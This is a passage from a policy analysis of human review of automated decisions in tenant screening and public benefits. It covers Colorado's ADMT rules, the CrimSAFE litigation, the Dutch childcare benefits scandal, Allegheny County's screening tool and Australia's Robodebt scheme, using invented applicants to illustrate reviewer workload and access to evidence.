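The same proposal addressed a problem tenants often face when a landlord holds a record it can't verify. If the company got the data from someone else and has no documents to support it, the affected person's own statement is enough to establish that the data is wrong. Gary's landlord got the eviction record from the screening company and has never seen a court document, so Gary's statement would be enough. In the October draft, the Department set separate procedures for data the company doesn't control, giving the company 15 days to tell the person how to approach the third party. For Gary, that would mean going back to the screening company.

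Finally, she can ask for meaningful human review and reconsideration of the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable." Under both drafts the company must acknowledge her request within 10 days and finish the review within 45.

These deadlines are too long for a vacant apartment. Suppose the landlord refuses Gary on March 1 and sends the disclosure on March 31. Gary asks for a review that day, and the landlord answers on May 15. Every step is on time, but another tenant has probably been living there since March. The August proposal would suspend an adverse decision during the review "where possible." A landlord could suspend a refusal to renew a lease by letting the tenant stay, but suspending a refusal of a new applicant would require keeping the apartment empty, and few landlords would agree that this was possible.

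### The reviewer in the statute

Colorado's definition of meaningful human review has five elements. The company must designate a person who:

- has authority to approve, modify or override the decision
- considers relevant, available primary evidence
- has training to conduct the review
- does not default to the score
- has enough information to understand the score's intended use, material limitations and categories of input, and the principal factors behind it

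The last element would be meaningless if the landlord knew no more about the score than SCHUFA's customers did. So the law also requires developers to give the companies that use their products a description of intended uses, known limitations and training data, along with instructions for human review. A developer can withhold trade secrets but must tell the company when it does.

Most of the listed requirements match the conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues. Authority gives the reviewer causal power, and the evidence and documentation give her epistemic access. The requirement not to default to the score comes closest to their condition of self-control, but nobody can verify from a single file that a reviewer has met it. The statute sets no minimum review time or maximum caseload.

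"Available" is ambiguous too. In Gary's case the primary evidence is a court record, which his landlord doesn't have but could get from the courthouse, perhaps for a small fee. If "available" means already in the file, the reviewer only has to read the score report. If it means obtainable with reasonable effort, she has to find the record and notice that the defendant was a different Gary Tolliver. The second reading fits the purpose of the law better, because a reviewer who sees only the information the software used will tend to repeat its mistake.

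### What the August proposal added

Attorney General Phil Weiser's department added much of the detail on August 11. "Whenever feasible," the reviewer should be someone who neither made the original decision nor is a subordinate of the person who did. The more serious the outcome, the more the reviewer must know about the subject. The reviewer's training must cover accuracy and objectivity, the information the software considered, and enough of the subject to recognize when more evidence would help. Upper management may not steer the reviewer's decision, and the company must protect the reviewer from retaliation.

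The proposal also barred automated decision software from assisting in the review. In October the Department clarified that reviewers may use tools that only summarize, translate or organize information. It also allowed outside reviewers, provided that the contract insulates their individual decisions from the company's influence and the company remains accountable. A landlord with two employees may have to hire an outside reviewer to find someone who isn't the original decision-maker's subordinate. But that reviewer would still depend on the landlord for further business, and a contract can't remove that pressure altogether.

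The reviewer must first decide what kind of review could change the outcome. If the software seems to have malfunctioned, she may have it corrected and run again. If it worked as designed but lacked information or considered the wrong things, she should look at the evidence the affected person has sent. The proposal gives the example of a tenant whose landlord declines to renew her lease because the software predicts she won't pay. In one version, the tenant's record lists rental violations that an investigation had cleared her of. Checking the software wouldn't help because it would still lack the result of the investigation, so the reviewer has to read the tenant's evidence. In another version, the data is correct, and the tenant has always paid on time and has no violations. The reviewer therefore suspects a fault and has the software audited. If the company can't repair it, the reviewer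 must examine the evidence afresh.

In a third example, a shopper applies for a store credit card at the checkout, is refused, and asks for a review. The reviewer can stop after confirming that the software worked and that the shopper's credit score was below the cutoff, and need not examine the underlying evidence.

This last example is hard to reconcile with the statute, which requires the reviewer to consider relevant, available primary evidence. It could also hurt tenants. The software that scored Gary worked as designed, and his score of 540 was below the cutoff of 600. A reviewer who followed the store-card example would uphold the refusal unless Gary had told her that the eviction case belonged to someone else. He could tell her only if he knew the case was in his file, so the quality of his review depends on whether he first asked for his data and read it closely.

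The company must explain the outcome of the review with reasons specific to the evidence, and not merely describe how the software works in general. It must also keep a record of:

- the reviewer's identity, authority and relevant training
- when she carried out the review
- the primary evidence available to her
- her access to the score's intended use, limitations, inputs and principal factors
- whether she approved, modified or overrode the output
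- her written justification

These records would have helped the Dutch tax administration, which could not always show that its officials had reviewed selected returns. The August proposal would also require the Colorado reviewer to write a justification whether she agreed or disagreed with the software. In the invented office where Joan's case was handled, a worker had to fill in a form only if she disagreed, which made agreeing easier. An investigator could see from the timestamps that somebody completed 50 reviews in an hour, although the proposal did not set a speed at which a review stops being meaningful.

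The proposal treats a full reversal of the original decision as a sign that the review was meaningful. This is reasonable evidence in a single case, since a reviewer who reversed a decision evidently had the power to do so. But the reversal rate would be a poor target, because a company could reverse some refusals at random and look better than one whose reviewers had carefully upheld correct decisions.

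### The October hearing and the adopted rules

Participants discussed this last point at the public hearing on October 26. According to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026), they disagreed about whether a review is meaningful because it is independent and well done or because it changes the outcome. They also disagreed about what "materially influence" should mean when a score and an independent human judgment agree. Financial institutions asked for an exemption for consumer reports, the files that federal credit-reporting law regulates. The statute has no such exemption. Adding one would matter a great deal to tenants because screening reports are usually consumer reports.

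Business groups asked for more time to comply, Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports. Writing for the Chamber, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the Department had published no estimate of what the rules would cost. He asked for at least twelve months after publication, or staged deadlines that began with the highest-impact duties, such as human review. EPIC, a privacy group, joined two other consumer organizations in urging stronger rules, and one of its lawyers testified at the hearing.

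The Department adopted its rules on November 19. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that they keep the right to human review, the factors for judging commercial reasonableness, and the company's burden of proving with specific evidence that a review would be unreasonable. In late November, the rules still needed a formal opinion from the Attorney General before becoming final, which happens 20 days after publication.

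Colorado's law may not be enforceable when it takes effect on January 1, because xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is challenging it in federal court. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask the court to block the law, and that the Attorney General can't enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on that motion.

Once enforcement begins, only the Attorney General can bring a case. A violation is a deceptive trade practice under the state's consumer protection law. If he thinks a company can fix the problem, he must first send a notice and allow 60 days, unless the company violated the law knowingly or repeatedly. This requirement expires in 2030. The affected person gets no new right to sue but keeps any claim she had under other laws, such as those against discrimination. For the first fiscal year, the legislature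 gave the Department $46,190, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. The Department has said that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, so a landlord who carelessly skips one review is unlikely to face a case.

### Four other designs

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions start to apply on the same day as Colorado's law. Articles 14 and 26 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) cover human oversight. The White House Office of Management and Budget set requirements for US federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21 (2025). Canada's Treasury Board has regulated federal departments through its Directive on Automated Decision-Making since 2019.

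| Design | Who reviews | With what information | With what power | At what stage | Does it reach private tenant screening? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | A trained person whom the company designates | Available primary evidence, and the score's purpose, limits, inputs and main factors | Approve, modify or override the decision | After an adverse decision, on request, if commercially reasonable | Yes |
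| California, privacy regulations | A person who knows how to interpret the score | The score and other relevant information | Make or change the decision | Before the decision, or on appeal as an alternative to an opt-out | In part |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competent, trained people whom the user of the system assigns | Enough to understand the system's capacities and limits and interpret its output | Disregard, override or reverse the output, or stop the system | While the system is in use | Only if the product assesses creditworthiness |
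| US memorandum M-25-21 | Trained federal staff | No fixed list | Intervene, and reconsider on appeal | During use, and after an adverse decision where appropriate | No |
| Canada's directive | A federal official, at the two higher impact levels | Documentation and training on the system | Make the final decision | Before the decision | No |

**California's** regulations, as CCIA points out, cover only technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. To stay outside them, a business needs a person who can interpret the score, analyzes it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. If a landlord with buildings in both California and Colorado has an agent do all this for every applicant, its California decisions fall outside the regulations, but Colorado's law still applies if the score had more than a trivial effect. If the landlord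 automates its California decisions instead, it must generally let applicants opt out, or else let them appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result.

California's regulations cover housing decisions but not public benefits, because the underlying privacy law regulates businesses. That law also excludes many small landlords, and it exempts much of what screening companies and landlords do with consumer reports, to the extent that federal credit-reporting law already governs it. The regulations may therefore miss much ordinary tenant screening.

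**The EU AI Act** divides responsibility for human oversight between the company that builds a high-risk system and the organization that uses it. Under Article 14, the builder must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes interpreting its output, staying aware of automation bias and disregarding the output when they think it is wrong. Under Article 26, the organization using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires anyone to look at every case or gives the affected person a right to request a review, though Article 86 gives that person a separate right to an explanation.

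High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim those benefits. The duties for these systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027. They apply only to AI, which excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The program that added up Joan's three pay stubs would probably fall outside the Act, even though it made the kind of mistake that a competent overseer could catch. The list of high-risk uses includes creditworthiness assessment but not tenant screening. A German landlord who bought a credit score produced by machine learning could therefore have duties under Article 26, while one who bought a prediction of how noisy a tenant would be might not.

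**M-25-21** applies when an AI output is a principal basis for a federal decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's access to housing or government services. This threshold is higher than Colorado's. Agencies must provide suitable human oversight and training, and give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements. The memorandum also doesn't bind the states, which run SNAP and Medicaid day to day. Applicants in those programs rely mainly on hearing rights under the Constitution and the program rules.

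**Canada's directive** covers fixed-rule software as well as AI. A department answers a questionnaire about each system, and the answers place the system on one of four levels according to how severe and how reversible its effects are. The system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. The directive doesn't apply to the provinces, which run most social assistance, or to private landlords. Its main weakness is that the department rates its own system, and a rating one level too low can remove the human reviewer from every case the system handles.

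Of the five laws, only Colorado's clearly covers ordinary private tenant screening. It has no minimum size for landlords, and under the October draft a landlord is still responsible for the decision when an outside company runs the software. Colorado puts the duty to review on the landlord and requires the developer to supply the information for it, whereas the CJEU put duties on SCHUFA itself. Colorado's arrangement seems better for an applicant who knows how to reach the landlord but has never heard of the screening company.

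### Should review depend on its cost?

Colorado requires a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable," a phrase the legislature did not define. In August the Department proposed seven factors, none of them decisive: the type of review, the size of the harm, whether it is reversible, how useful the primary evidence would be, the company's size and capacity, the added cost and technical feasibility, and the availability of qualified reviewers. If an adverse decision is a "severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need," the Department would presume that review is reasonable. The company could rebut this by showing that a review is technically or financially impossible, or that it could not change the outcome.

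There is a good case for some limit. The law covers store cards as well as homes, and a full review of every refused card would cost more than it is worth to most shoppers. Reviewers' time is also scarce, so if a company has to give hopeless requests the same attention as promising ones, the applicant with a real mistake in her file will get a more hurried review. A landlord who rents out three apartments can't keep an independent, trained reviewer on staff.

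Cost is a weaker excuse for skipping human review in housing than in consumer credit. Suppose a review takes half an hour of a $40-an-hour employee's time, and one in 20 refused applicants asks for one. A card company that refuses 50,000 people a year would do 2,500 reviews, at a cost of $50,000. A landlord who refuses 200 applicants would do ten, at a cost of $200. Training and record-keeping would add to both figures, and a system audit could cost far more. Still, checking whether an eviction record belongs to the applicant costs little compared with what the applicant loses if refused housing over someone else's record.

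The limit also rewards badly designed systems. A landlord who buys a bare score, with no underlying records or explanation, makes every later review more expensive and less feasible, and both count in the landlord's favor under the proposed factors. A landlord who paid more for a product that shows the court record has a weaker excuse for refusing a review. The exception for reviews that "could not change" the outcome has a similar flaw. A landlord who refuses everyone below 600 can argue that no review could help Gary, even though the landlord chose to allow no exceptions. The Department could close this gap by asking whether the outcome would change if the data were correct and the reviewer could depart from the cutoff.

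The presumption for basic needs helps, but its wording is narrow. A landlord may argue that refusing an applicant does no irreversible harm because the applicant can look for another apartment. In its own example, however, the Department applies the presumption to the tenant who loses her lease renewal because she would be losing housing, without considering whether she could find another home. Gary would have a much stronger case if the rules clearly applied the presumption to every refusal or loss of a home.

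A company that refuses a review has to justify the refusal with specific evidence only if the Attorney General asks for it. The applicant can't take the question to court under this law. The limit therefore lets the company, which would have to pay for the review, make the first decision and usually the final one. Canada also limits human involvement, but it does so according to the likely harm to the person, and a department has to set the level before it starts using the system. That is the better basis for decisions about homes and benefits, because a wrong refusal does as much harm when the landlord is small or the software is hard to check. Small landlords could meet such a duty by sharing an outside reviewer, which the October draft would already allow.

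## What the reviewer can see

Colorado's law requires a reviewer to consider the primary evidence and know the principal factors behind a score. She needs both because each reveals mistakes the other doesn't.

A reviewer who has only the score can't check it. Suppose two applicants for an apartment both score 540, one because he has often missed rent and the other because the screening company matched him to a stranger's record. A leasing agent who sees only the scores has no basis for treating the two applicants differently and no way to find the mistake.

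TechEquity's *Screened Out of Housing* (2024) surveyed 400 California landlords and found that almost two-thirds had received screening reports with an AI-generated score or recommendation. Many of those reports probably contained other information too, but the National Consumer Law Center's *Digital Denials* (2023) says that some landlords receive only the score or recommendation.

### Four kinds of information

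Suppose Gary Tolliver applies to another building. This time the screening company attaches a 2019 burglary conviction to his file. It belongs to another Gary Tolliver, who was born in 1979 and lives two counties away. The applicant was born in 1986 and has no criminal record. Whether the leasing agent can discover the mistake depends on which of four kinds of information she has: the score, the factors behind it, the primary evidence, and facts the system never had.

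If the reviewer sees only **the score**, "high risk," she can catch mistakes in how the landlord used it. She might notice that the report names another applicant, or that the software recommended refusing someone it rated low risk. Gary's report has his name on it and the recommendation matches the rating, so she sees nothing wrong.

**The factors** are what raised or lowered the score, such as "felony conviction, 2019." The reviewer can use them to catch a factor that shouldn't count, like a conviction older than the landlord's limit, or one that contradicts what she already knows. If the report dated the conviction to 1995, she could work out that Gary was nine at the time. A 2019 conviction is plausible, but she knows to ask him about it.

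The primary evidence is the court record. If it gives the defendant's date of birth, the reviewer can compare that with the date on Gary's application and see that the screening company matched the wrong man. The record should also show whether the court convicted anyone, and of what. The company's summary is weaker evidence because it may leave out the detail that would expose the mistake.

**Facts the system never had** can matter even when the agent has the court record. Some courts remove dates of birth from public records, and Gary might then need a fingerprint check to prove that the conviction isn't his. If the conviction were his, the record wouldn't show that he had since held a job for six years and always paid his rent. She can't find such facts by rechecking the company's data, so she has to ask Gary, and he can answer usefully only if he knows what the company reported.

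### The CrimSAFE case

A landlord in Connecticut hid criminal records from the employee who dealt with applicants. In April 2016, Carmen Arroyo asked to move to a larger apartment in her building in Windham so that her son Mikhail could leave his nursing home and live with her. An accident the year before had left him unable to walk or talk. WinnResidential, which managed the building, screened him with CrimSAFE, a product of CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions. The on-site manager entered his details and received the result "Record(s) Found," with an instruction to verify that the records applied to him and then follow the landlord's screening policies.

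She had no way to verify them. CrimSAFE shows every new user the full data by default, but WinnResidential had turned this off for on-site staff, according to the District of Connecticut's decision in *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr, et al. v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (2023). An executive testified that the company feared staff would let personal interests, such as leasing commissions, influence their decisions.

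Senior managers could see the case number, filing date, offense and any outcome, but even they couldn't see which of 36 offense subcategories CoreLogic had assigned to the record. This mattered because the landlord sets a time limit for each subcategory, and the software flags only records within that limit.

The on-site manager told Ms. Arroyo that her son's application had failed and gave her CoreLogic's phone number. Ms. Arroyo didn't learn until December that the record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania, from about a year before the accident. She got the charge withdrawn in April 2017. WinnResidential accepted Mikhail that June, ten days after a state commission held a hearing on her complaint, and later agreed to pay $50,000 in a settlement.

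Unlike the conviction in Gary's file, this record belonged to the applicant, so comparing birth dates would only have confirmed the match. The database didn't include Mikhail's injury, which made another theft practically impossible. His mother had told the on-site manager that he was disabled, but the manager couldn't see the charge. The executives could see the charge, but the screening report didn't mention his disability. Ms. Arroyo later told more senior staff about his disability, but WinnResidential didn't change its decision until June 2017, so lack of information wasn't the only obstacle.

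Ms. Arroyo and the Connecticut Fair Housing Center sued CoreLogic under the Fair Housing Act, the main US law against housing discrimination. They argued that CrimSAFE disproportionately excluded Black and Latino applicants and kept landlords from assessing people individually. CoreLogic had advertised that the product "frees your staff from interpreting criminal records."

After a ten-day trial, the court ruled for CoreLogic on these claims in July 2023. The landlord chose which records counted, who could see them, how to review them and whom to accept. The court saw nothing inherently wrong with hiding records from on-site staff, since a landlord might want specially trained people to assess them or want to protect applicants' privacy. It did find that CoreLogic had violated the Fair Credit Reporting Act by preventing Ms. Arroyo from getting her son's file for some months.

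The Second Circuit ruled even more favorably for CoreLogic on appeal in *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026). It held that the Fair Housing Act can apply to screening companies, but that CoreLogic had not directly caused this refusal because the landlord's own choices came in between. It also held that the Center had no standing to sue, and reversed the credit-reporting ruling because Ms. Arroyo had never supplied a valid copy of the certificate that let her act for her son.

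The CJEU asked in the SCHUFA case how heavily the bank relied on the score, while the Second Circuit asked who controlled the decision. The two courts were applying different laws, so their rulings don't conflict. Oddly, though, under the American approach, WinnResidential's choice to keep its on-site staff uninformed became one of the facts that helped CoreLogic avoid liability.

The outcome might be different for a company that designs the scoring formula itself. The Second Circuit stressed that the screening policies in Windham didn't originate with CoreLogic, and a company would find that harder to argue about its own formula. CoreLogic's screening business is now called SafeRent, and NCLC's *Louis et al v. Saferent Solutions, LLC et al* describes a Massachusetts lawsuit over SafeRent's tenant score. In July 2023, the federal court there largely refused to dismiss the case, though it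 had not yet tested the evidence.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch officials had the opposite problem, because they could examine a parent's file but didn't know why the software had selected it. From 2013 the tax administration used a model to score parents' applications for childcare allowance for the risk of mistakes, and officials manually checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that these officials received no information about why an application had scored high. One of the factors in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

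The administration also reclaimed whole allowances over small mistakes, such as a missing signature. It wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, many of whom fell deep into debt. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

An official who sees a family's file but not the factors behind the model's score can still check whether the childcare hours and fees add up. But she can't judge whether those factors justified selecting the family, or notice when the same factor recurs across files. An official who saw "not a Dutch citizen" listed in one high-scoring file after another could have asked why citizenship affected the score.

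Showing officials the factors would have given them a chance to notice the discrimination, though it wouldn't have changed the practice of reclaiming everything over a small mistake, which did much of the damage. The Dutch data protection authority now expects officials to know these factors.

### How landlords read screening reports

A reviewer who has the details may still not use them well. In *Which Information Matters?*, Wonyoung So (2022) recruited 209 self-described landlords through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each judged 25 invented applicants with fair credit. Five had no record, ten had a less serious one, such as an arrest, a misdemeanor or a dismissed eviction case, and ten had a serious one, such as a felony conviction or an eviction order.

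Each landlord saw one of three report formats. The approximate acceptance rates below follow from the odds ratios in the paper.

| What the landlord saw | No record | Less serious record | Serious record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that a record existed | 92% | 74% | 73% |
| A risk score of low, mid or high, with details behind a link | 95% | 62% | 39% |
| The details, with no risk score | 95% | 72% | 60% |

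Landlords who saw only that a record existed couldn't tell a dismissed case from an eviction order, and accepted applicants with either kind of record about equally often. Those who saw the details were harsher on applicants with serious records but no more generous toward those with less serious ones.

They made little use of the details of eviction cases. They accepted about 74 percent of applicants whose cases had been dismissed or settled, or had no known outcome, and 68 percent of those with an eviction order, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yet most eviction cases don't end in eviction. In Washington, DC, So notes, only 5.5 percent of those filed in 2018 did.

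Landlords accepted applicants with records least often when they saw a risk score. When they accepted such an applicant on condition of a security deposit, seeing the score also raised the deposit they asked for by about 0.35 to 0.4 months' rent. According to So, automation bias explains these results.

The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the score from that of the layout, because the format with the score also put the details behind a link, which some landlords may not have clicked. Refusing more applicants with serious records isn't necessarily a mistake. The drop in acceptances for applicants with less serious records is more worrying, because those records included arrests without a conviction and eviction cases that a judge had dismissed.

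About 87 percent of the participants managed ten homes or fewer, so the results may not apply to a company like WinnResidential. None of the invented records belonged to the wrong person, so the experiment didn't test whether landlords would catch the mistake in Gary's file.

### Call screeners with the wrong scores

Workers at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether the county should investigate calls about possible abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses records about the family to score each call from 1 to 20. The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the score workers saw was sometimes too low or too high.

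De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, analyzed 11,802 referrals and compared the scores that workers saw with the ones they should have seen. Among calls with a displayed score from 11 to 15, workers sent almost 60 percent for investigation when the correct score was higher than the one shown, and about 30 percent of the others. The results supported these choices, as investigators offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range.

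The workers were less successful with scores that were too high. Across most of the range, they investigated calls with these scores about as often as calls with accurate ones. At the top of the range, the tool labeled some calls "mandatory," and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. Workers sent 66 percent of all calls with this label for investigation, and 57 percent of those labeled by mistake. This is less encouraging for benefit claimants, because a fraud score that is too high is the kind of error that leads an agency to investigate or refuse an innocent person.

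De-Arteaga and colleagues think that access to other information helped. The workers knew what the caller had reported, and they could look up the family's history in the county's data system, which still held the correct information. They had also learned to make these decisions without a score, and newer workers might not do as well. The researchers studied past decisions, so they couldn't test these explanations. They also can't show that workers noticed the mistakes, since a worker who ignored the score and judged the call on its merits would have produced much the same pattern.

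The tool didn't show the factors behind its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that showing them might have exposed the glitch, but might also have discouraged workers from opening the original records. Joan Pruitt's eligibility worker could similarly fail to check the pay stubs if the screen listed "Monthly income: $2,460," which looks like it was copied from them but is a total the software calculated.

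### What the housing records leave out

The Allegheny workers could correct some scores with data the county already held. That is harder with homeless applicants, whose most serious problems may not be in any database. Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, studied a tool that a US county had used for more than two years to rank people for housing. The tool predicts three outcomes for someone who stays homeless another year: more than four emergency room visits, a mental health hospital stay paid for by Medicaid, and a jail booking. It scores each person from 1 to 10, with higher scores meaning greater risk.

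The tool replaced a questionnaire that asked, for example, whether applicants had exchanged sex for money. The county worried that such questions could retraumatize people and produce inaccurate answers. But administrative records have gaps too. A man who avoids emergency rooms because he fears the bill may get a lower score than someone equally ill who has ten visits on record.

County workers can use an alternative assessment, based on the applicant's own answers, if the county has less than 90 days of data about him or if they believe the tool's score doesn't reflect his vulnerability. In rare cases they can ask the county to prioritize him even though both scores are low. To use these powers well, they need to talk to the applicant and know what the tool predicts. A worker who thinks the tool's score measures illness may not realize that it depends on the applicant's expected use of hospitals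 and jails.

Kuo and colleagues interviewed county workers who run the tool, staff of outside housing services, and people who were or had been homeless. Using partly finished comic strips about eight stages of the tool's design, they asked participants for ideas about each stage before revealing what the county had done. Participants raised concerns about the tool's objective, the model's design, the choice of data and how the county used the score. They also said the method helped reveal hidden assumptions. The interviews show that people without technical training can criticize a score in detail once somebody explains how it works, but can't establish how often the score is wrong.

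### Order, color and context

The order in which a screen presents information can affect the decision. CrimSAFE's report on Mikhail Arroyo displayed "disqualifying records were found" before the request to verify them. The District of Connecticut thought no landlord could reasonably take this as a decision, partly because the credit result next to it could read "decline" while the criminal result read only "Record(s) Found." Yet the on-site manager treated it as a refusal. Some of CoreLogic's other customers had changed the message to "further review," which at least makes it clear to staff that they still have something to do. A landlord could also show the evidence first, so that the agent forms her own view before she sees the score.

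None of these three studies tested color, but color could easily exaggerate small differences. If a screen shows scores below 600 in red and the rest in green, an applicant with 599 looks the same as one with 450 and different from one with 601. A plain scale with the cutoff marked would show the agent which cases are close to it.

Reviewers also need to know what a score means. Allegheny's scores are ranks that each cover about 5 percent of cases, so a 20 places a child in the 5 percent at highest risk but doesn't show how likely harm is. For every child on a call, the tool makes one prediction about another call to the hotline and one about removal from home, but it shows only the highest score overall. The worker can't tell from that number which child or which outcome it refers to.

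Landlords have even less information. According to the US consumer finance regulator's *Tenant Background Checks Market Report* (CFPB, 2022), there is no independent or public evidence that screening reports reliably predict tenants' behavior. Gary's agent might therefore not know whether tenants who score 540 miss rent much more often than those who score 600, or only slightly more often.

Listing the records without a score doesn't solve the problem if the list is confusing. In a review of 25 sample reports from 20 screening companies, So also found that many had empty fields or treated an arrest, a charge and a sentence as a single event. One gave a dollar amount for an eviction case without showing whether the landlord had claimed it or a judge had ordered it. These gaps can be very misleading. In New York in 2019, fewer than one in five felony arrests led to a conviction.

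### Can a reviewer see too much?

More information can overwhelm a reviewer. Allegheny's system holds hundreds of pieces of data, and the county introduced the score because workers struggled to use them consistently. In So's experiment, landlords who saw full details still treated dismissed eviction cases much like eviction orders. A screening company could show, next to each factor, only the few details most likely to prove it wrong. For a criminal record, these are the name, date of birth, charge, outcome and date, so Gary's agent would see the two different birth dates side by side.

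The risk of prejudice is harder to deal with, and hiding information sometimes helps the applicant. In one comparison from the trial, CoreLogic's unfiltered product found criminal records for 14 percent of applicants, while CrimSAFE reported them for 6 percent of the same group. The other 8 percent were probably better off because the landlord didn't see records it had already decided were irrelevant.

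But access to more information doesn't always make decisions more unequal. Allegheny's workers had the full data, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found that after the county introduced the score, the rate of investigations fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. These changes don't show that either rate was fair.

A landlord can hide information that shouldn't affect the decision, such as a photograph or a conviction older than the landlord's own time limit, and still show what the reviewer needs to check the score. Some details fall into both groups. The agent needs Gary's name and date of birth to spot the wrong match, but they may also suggest his ethnicity and reveal his age. One employee could confirm that the record belongs to the applicant, and another could make the decision without seeing his name.

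WinnResidential had also divided access to information among its staff, and the trial court was right that this can serve a fair purpose. But someone with access has to examine the record before anyone refuses the applicant. In Windham, the employee who told Ms. Arroyo that her son couldn't move in had no access to the record.

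## The reviewer's time and authority to disagree

A leasing agent who can see the right court record still needs a few minutes to compare the birth dates and permission to act on what she finds. Her employer controls both. Even when reviewers can see everything in the file, an office can make their review nominal by assigning them too many cases or making it unpleasant to disagree with the score.

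### Minutes per case

An office can estimate how much time its reviewers will have before it switches the software on:

minutes per case = (number of reviewers × minutes each has for reviews) ÷ number of cases

A hypothetical benefits office has 10 reviewers, each with 120 hours a month for reviews after meetings, training and leave. Together they have 72,000 minutes, or 18 minutes for each of the 4,000 cases the software flags a month. In this example, checking the primary evidence takes 45 minutes, because the reviewer has to open the documents, compare them with what the claimant reported and often phone the claimant or her employer. At that rate, the office can properly review only 1,600 cases a month, or 40 percent.

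The office's statistics may not show the shortfall. At 18 minutes a case, each reviewer closes 20 cases in a six-hour day, and by the end of the month the office has closed all 4,000. A reviewer doing proper checks could close only eight a day, so reviewers will probably get through the other 12 by accepting the score.

The office could give reviewers enough time by raising the threshold until only 1,600 flagged cases remain, but some of the cases it drops will contain real mistakes. Looking for a faulty rule may work better. If 1,000 of the flags come from households like Joan Pruitt's, whose employer paid her three times that month, correcting the rule would remove all of them without missing any mistakes.

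The office can also hire more staff. At 45 minutes each, 4,000 cases take 3,000 hours, so it would need 25 reviewers instead of 10. The estimate depends heavily on how many cases are simple. Suppose 2,400 of the 4,000 take five minutes, as Joan's might once somebody opens her pay stubs, and the other 1,600 take 45. The total falls to 1,400 hours, and 12 reviewers would be enough. Until an office times its reviewers on real files, it can't know whether it needs two more people or fifteen.

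If it can do neither, the office has to choose which decisions to review first. Nevada's SNAP software puts the most likely and most expensive errors first, which makes sense for recovering money. To protect claimants, reviewers would start with the decisions that could do the most harm, such as ending a family's food assistance.

Either way, the office has to decide what happens to the 2,400 unreviewed cases. If it keeps paying those claimants, the public bears the cost of the staff shortage. If it lets the scores take effect, the claimants bear that cost, and in the EU or the UK the office may be making solely automated decisions. If it makes new applicants wait, the backlog grows by 2,400 a month. After six months, the whole team would need nine months to clear it, even if the software flagged nothing new.

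### What regulators say about time

The Dutch Data Protection Authority wrote in the consultation draft of *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) that the less time a reviewer has, the less meaningful her intervention will be. But there is "no ideal time unit," because the right amount depends on the context. A decision with milder consequences may need less time.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, takes a similar view. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) uses the example of a photograph of a driver. A reviewer can confirm almost at once that the picture shows someone driving, but needs longer to judge whether the driver is breaking the law.

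Both are right not to set a single minimum review time. Five minutes would be too long for a mistyped address and far too short for a disputed disability. But an agency could set its own minimum for each type of decision. The Dutch draft suggests a way to find one, which is to test the process with reviewers before launch, using made-up files if necessary, and measure how long they take. Publishing the result alongside the agency's monthly caseload would help outsiders work out whether reviewers have enough time for each case.

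The Dutch Data Protection Authority also wants organizations to ask how many cases reviewers assess each day and whether they have to reach a minimum. A daily quota counts a two-minute approval the same as a 45-minute investigation, so it penalizes reviewers who find problems and have to spend longer on those files.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme removed most of the manual checks from welfare debt recovery. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme compared it with what came before in an overview available in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

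For years, the Department of Human Services had compared the income that welfare recipients declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. It couldn't investigate every discrepancy, so compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies where overpayment was most likely. An officer checked the file and contacted the recipient. If the recipient couldn't explain the difference, the officer required the employer to provide more detailed pay records. The department might then demand repayment, but not before these checks.

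In 2015 the government approved a plan to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three past financial years. That is about 289,000 for each year, more than 14 times as many as before. If an old-style review took three hours (an invented figure), the plan would have needed about 2.6 million hours, or a year's work from 1,800 officers with the same hours as the reviewers in the example above. The department expected the measure to save A$1.1 billion, which depended on keeping its staff out of the process.

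The system did this by relying on weaker evidence. It prompted recipients to go online and explain a discrepancy, sometimes in income from five years earlier. If they didn't respond, or couldn't document a different figure, it spread the employer's total evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year. It did the same for people who logged on and confirmed that the total was correct, without warning them that their answer would be used this way.

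Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her total earnings of A$13,000 average A$500 a fortnight over the year, so she appears to have hidden A$500 of income in every fortnight she was on benefits. An officer with her pay records would see that she had earned nothing in those fortnights. Michigan's MiDAS system had made a similar mistake, but Australian law expressly based a person's entitlement on what she earned in each fortnight.

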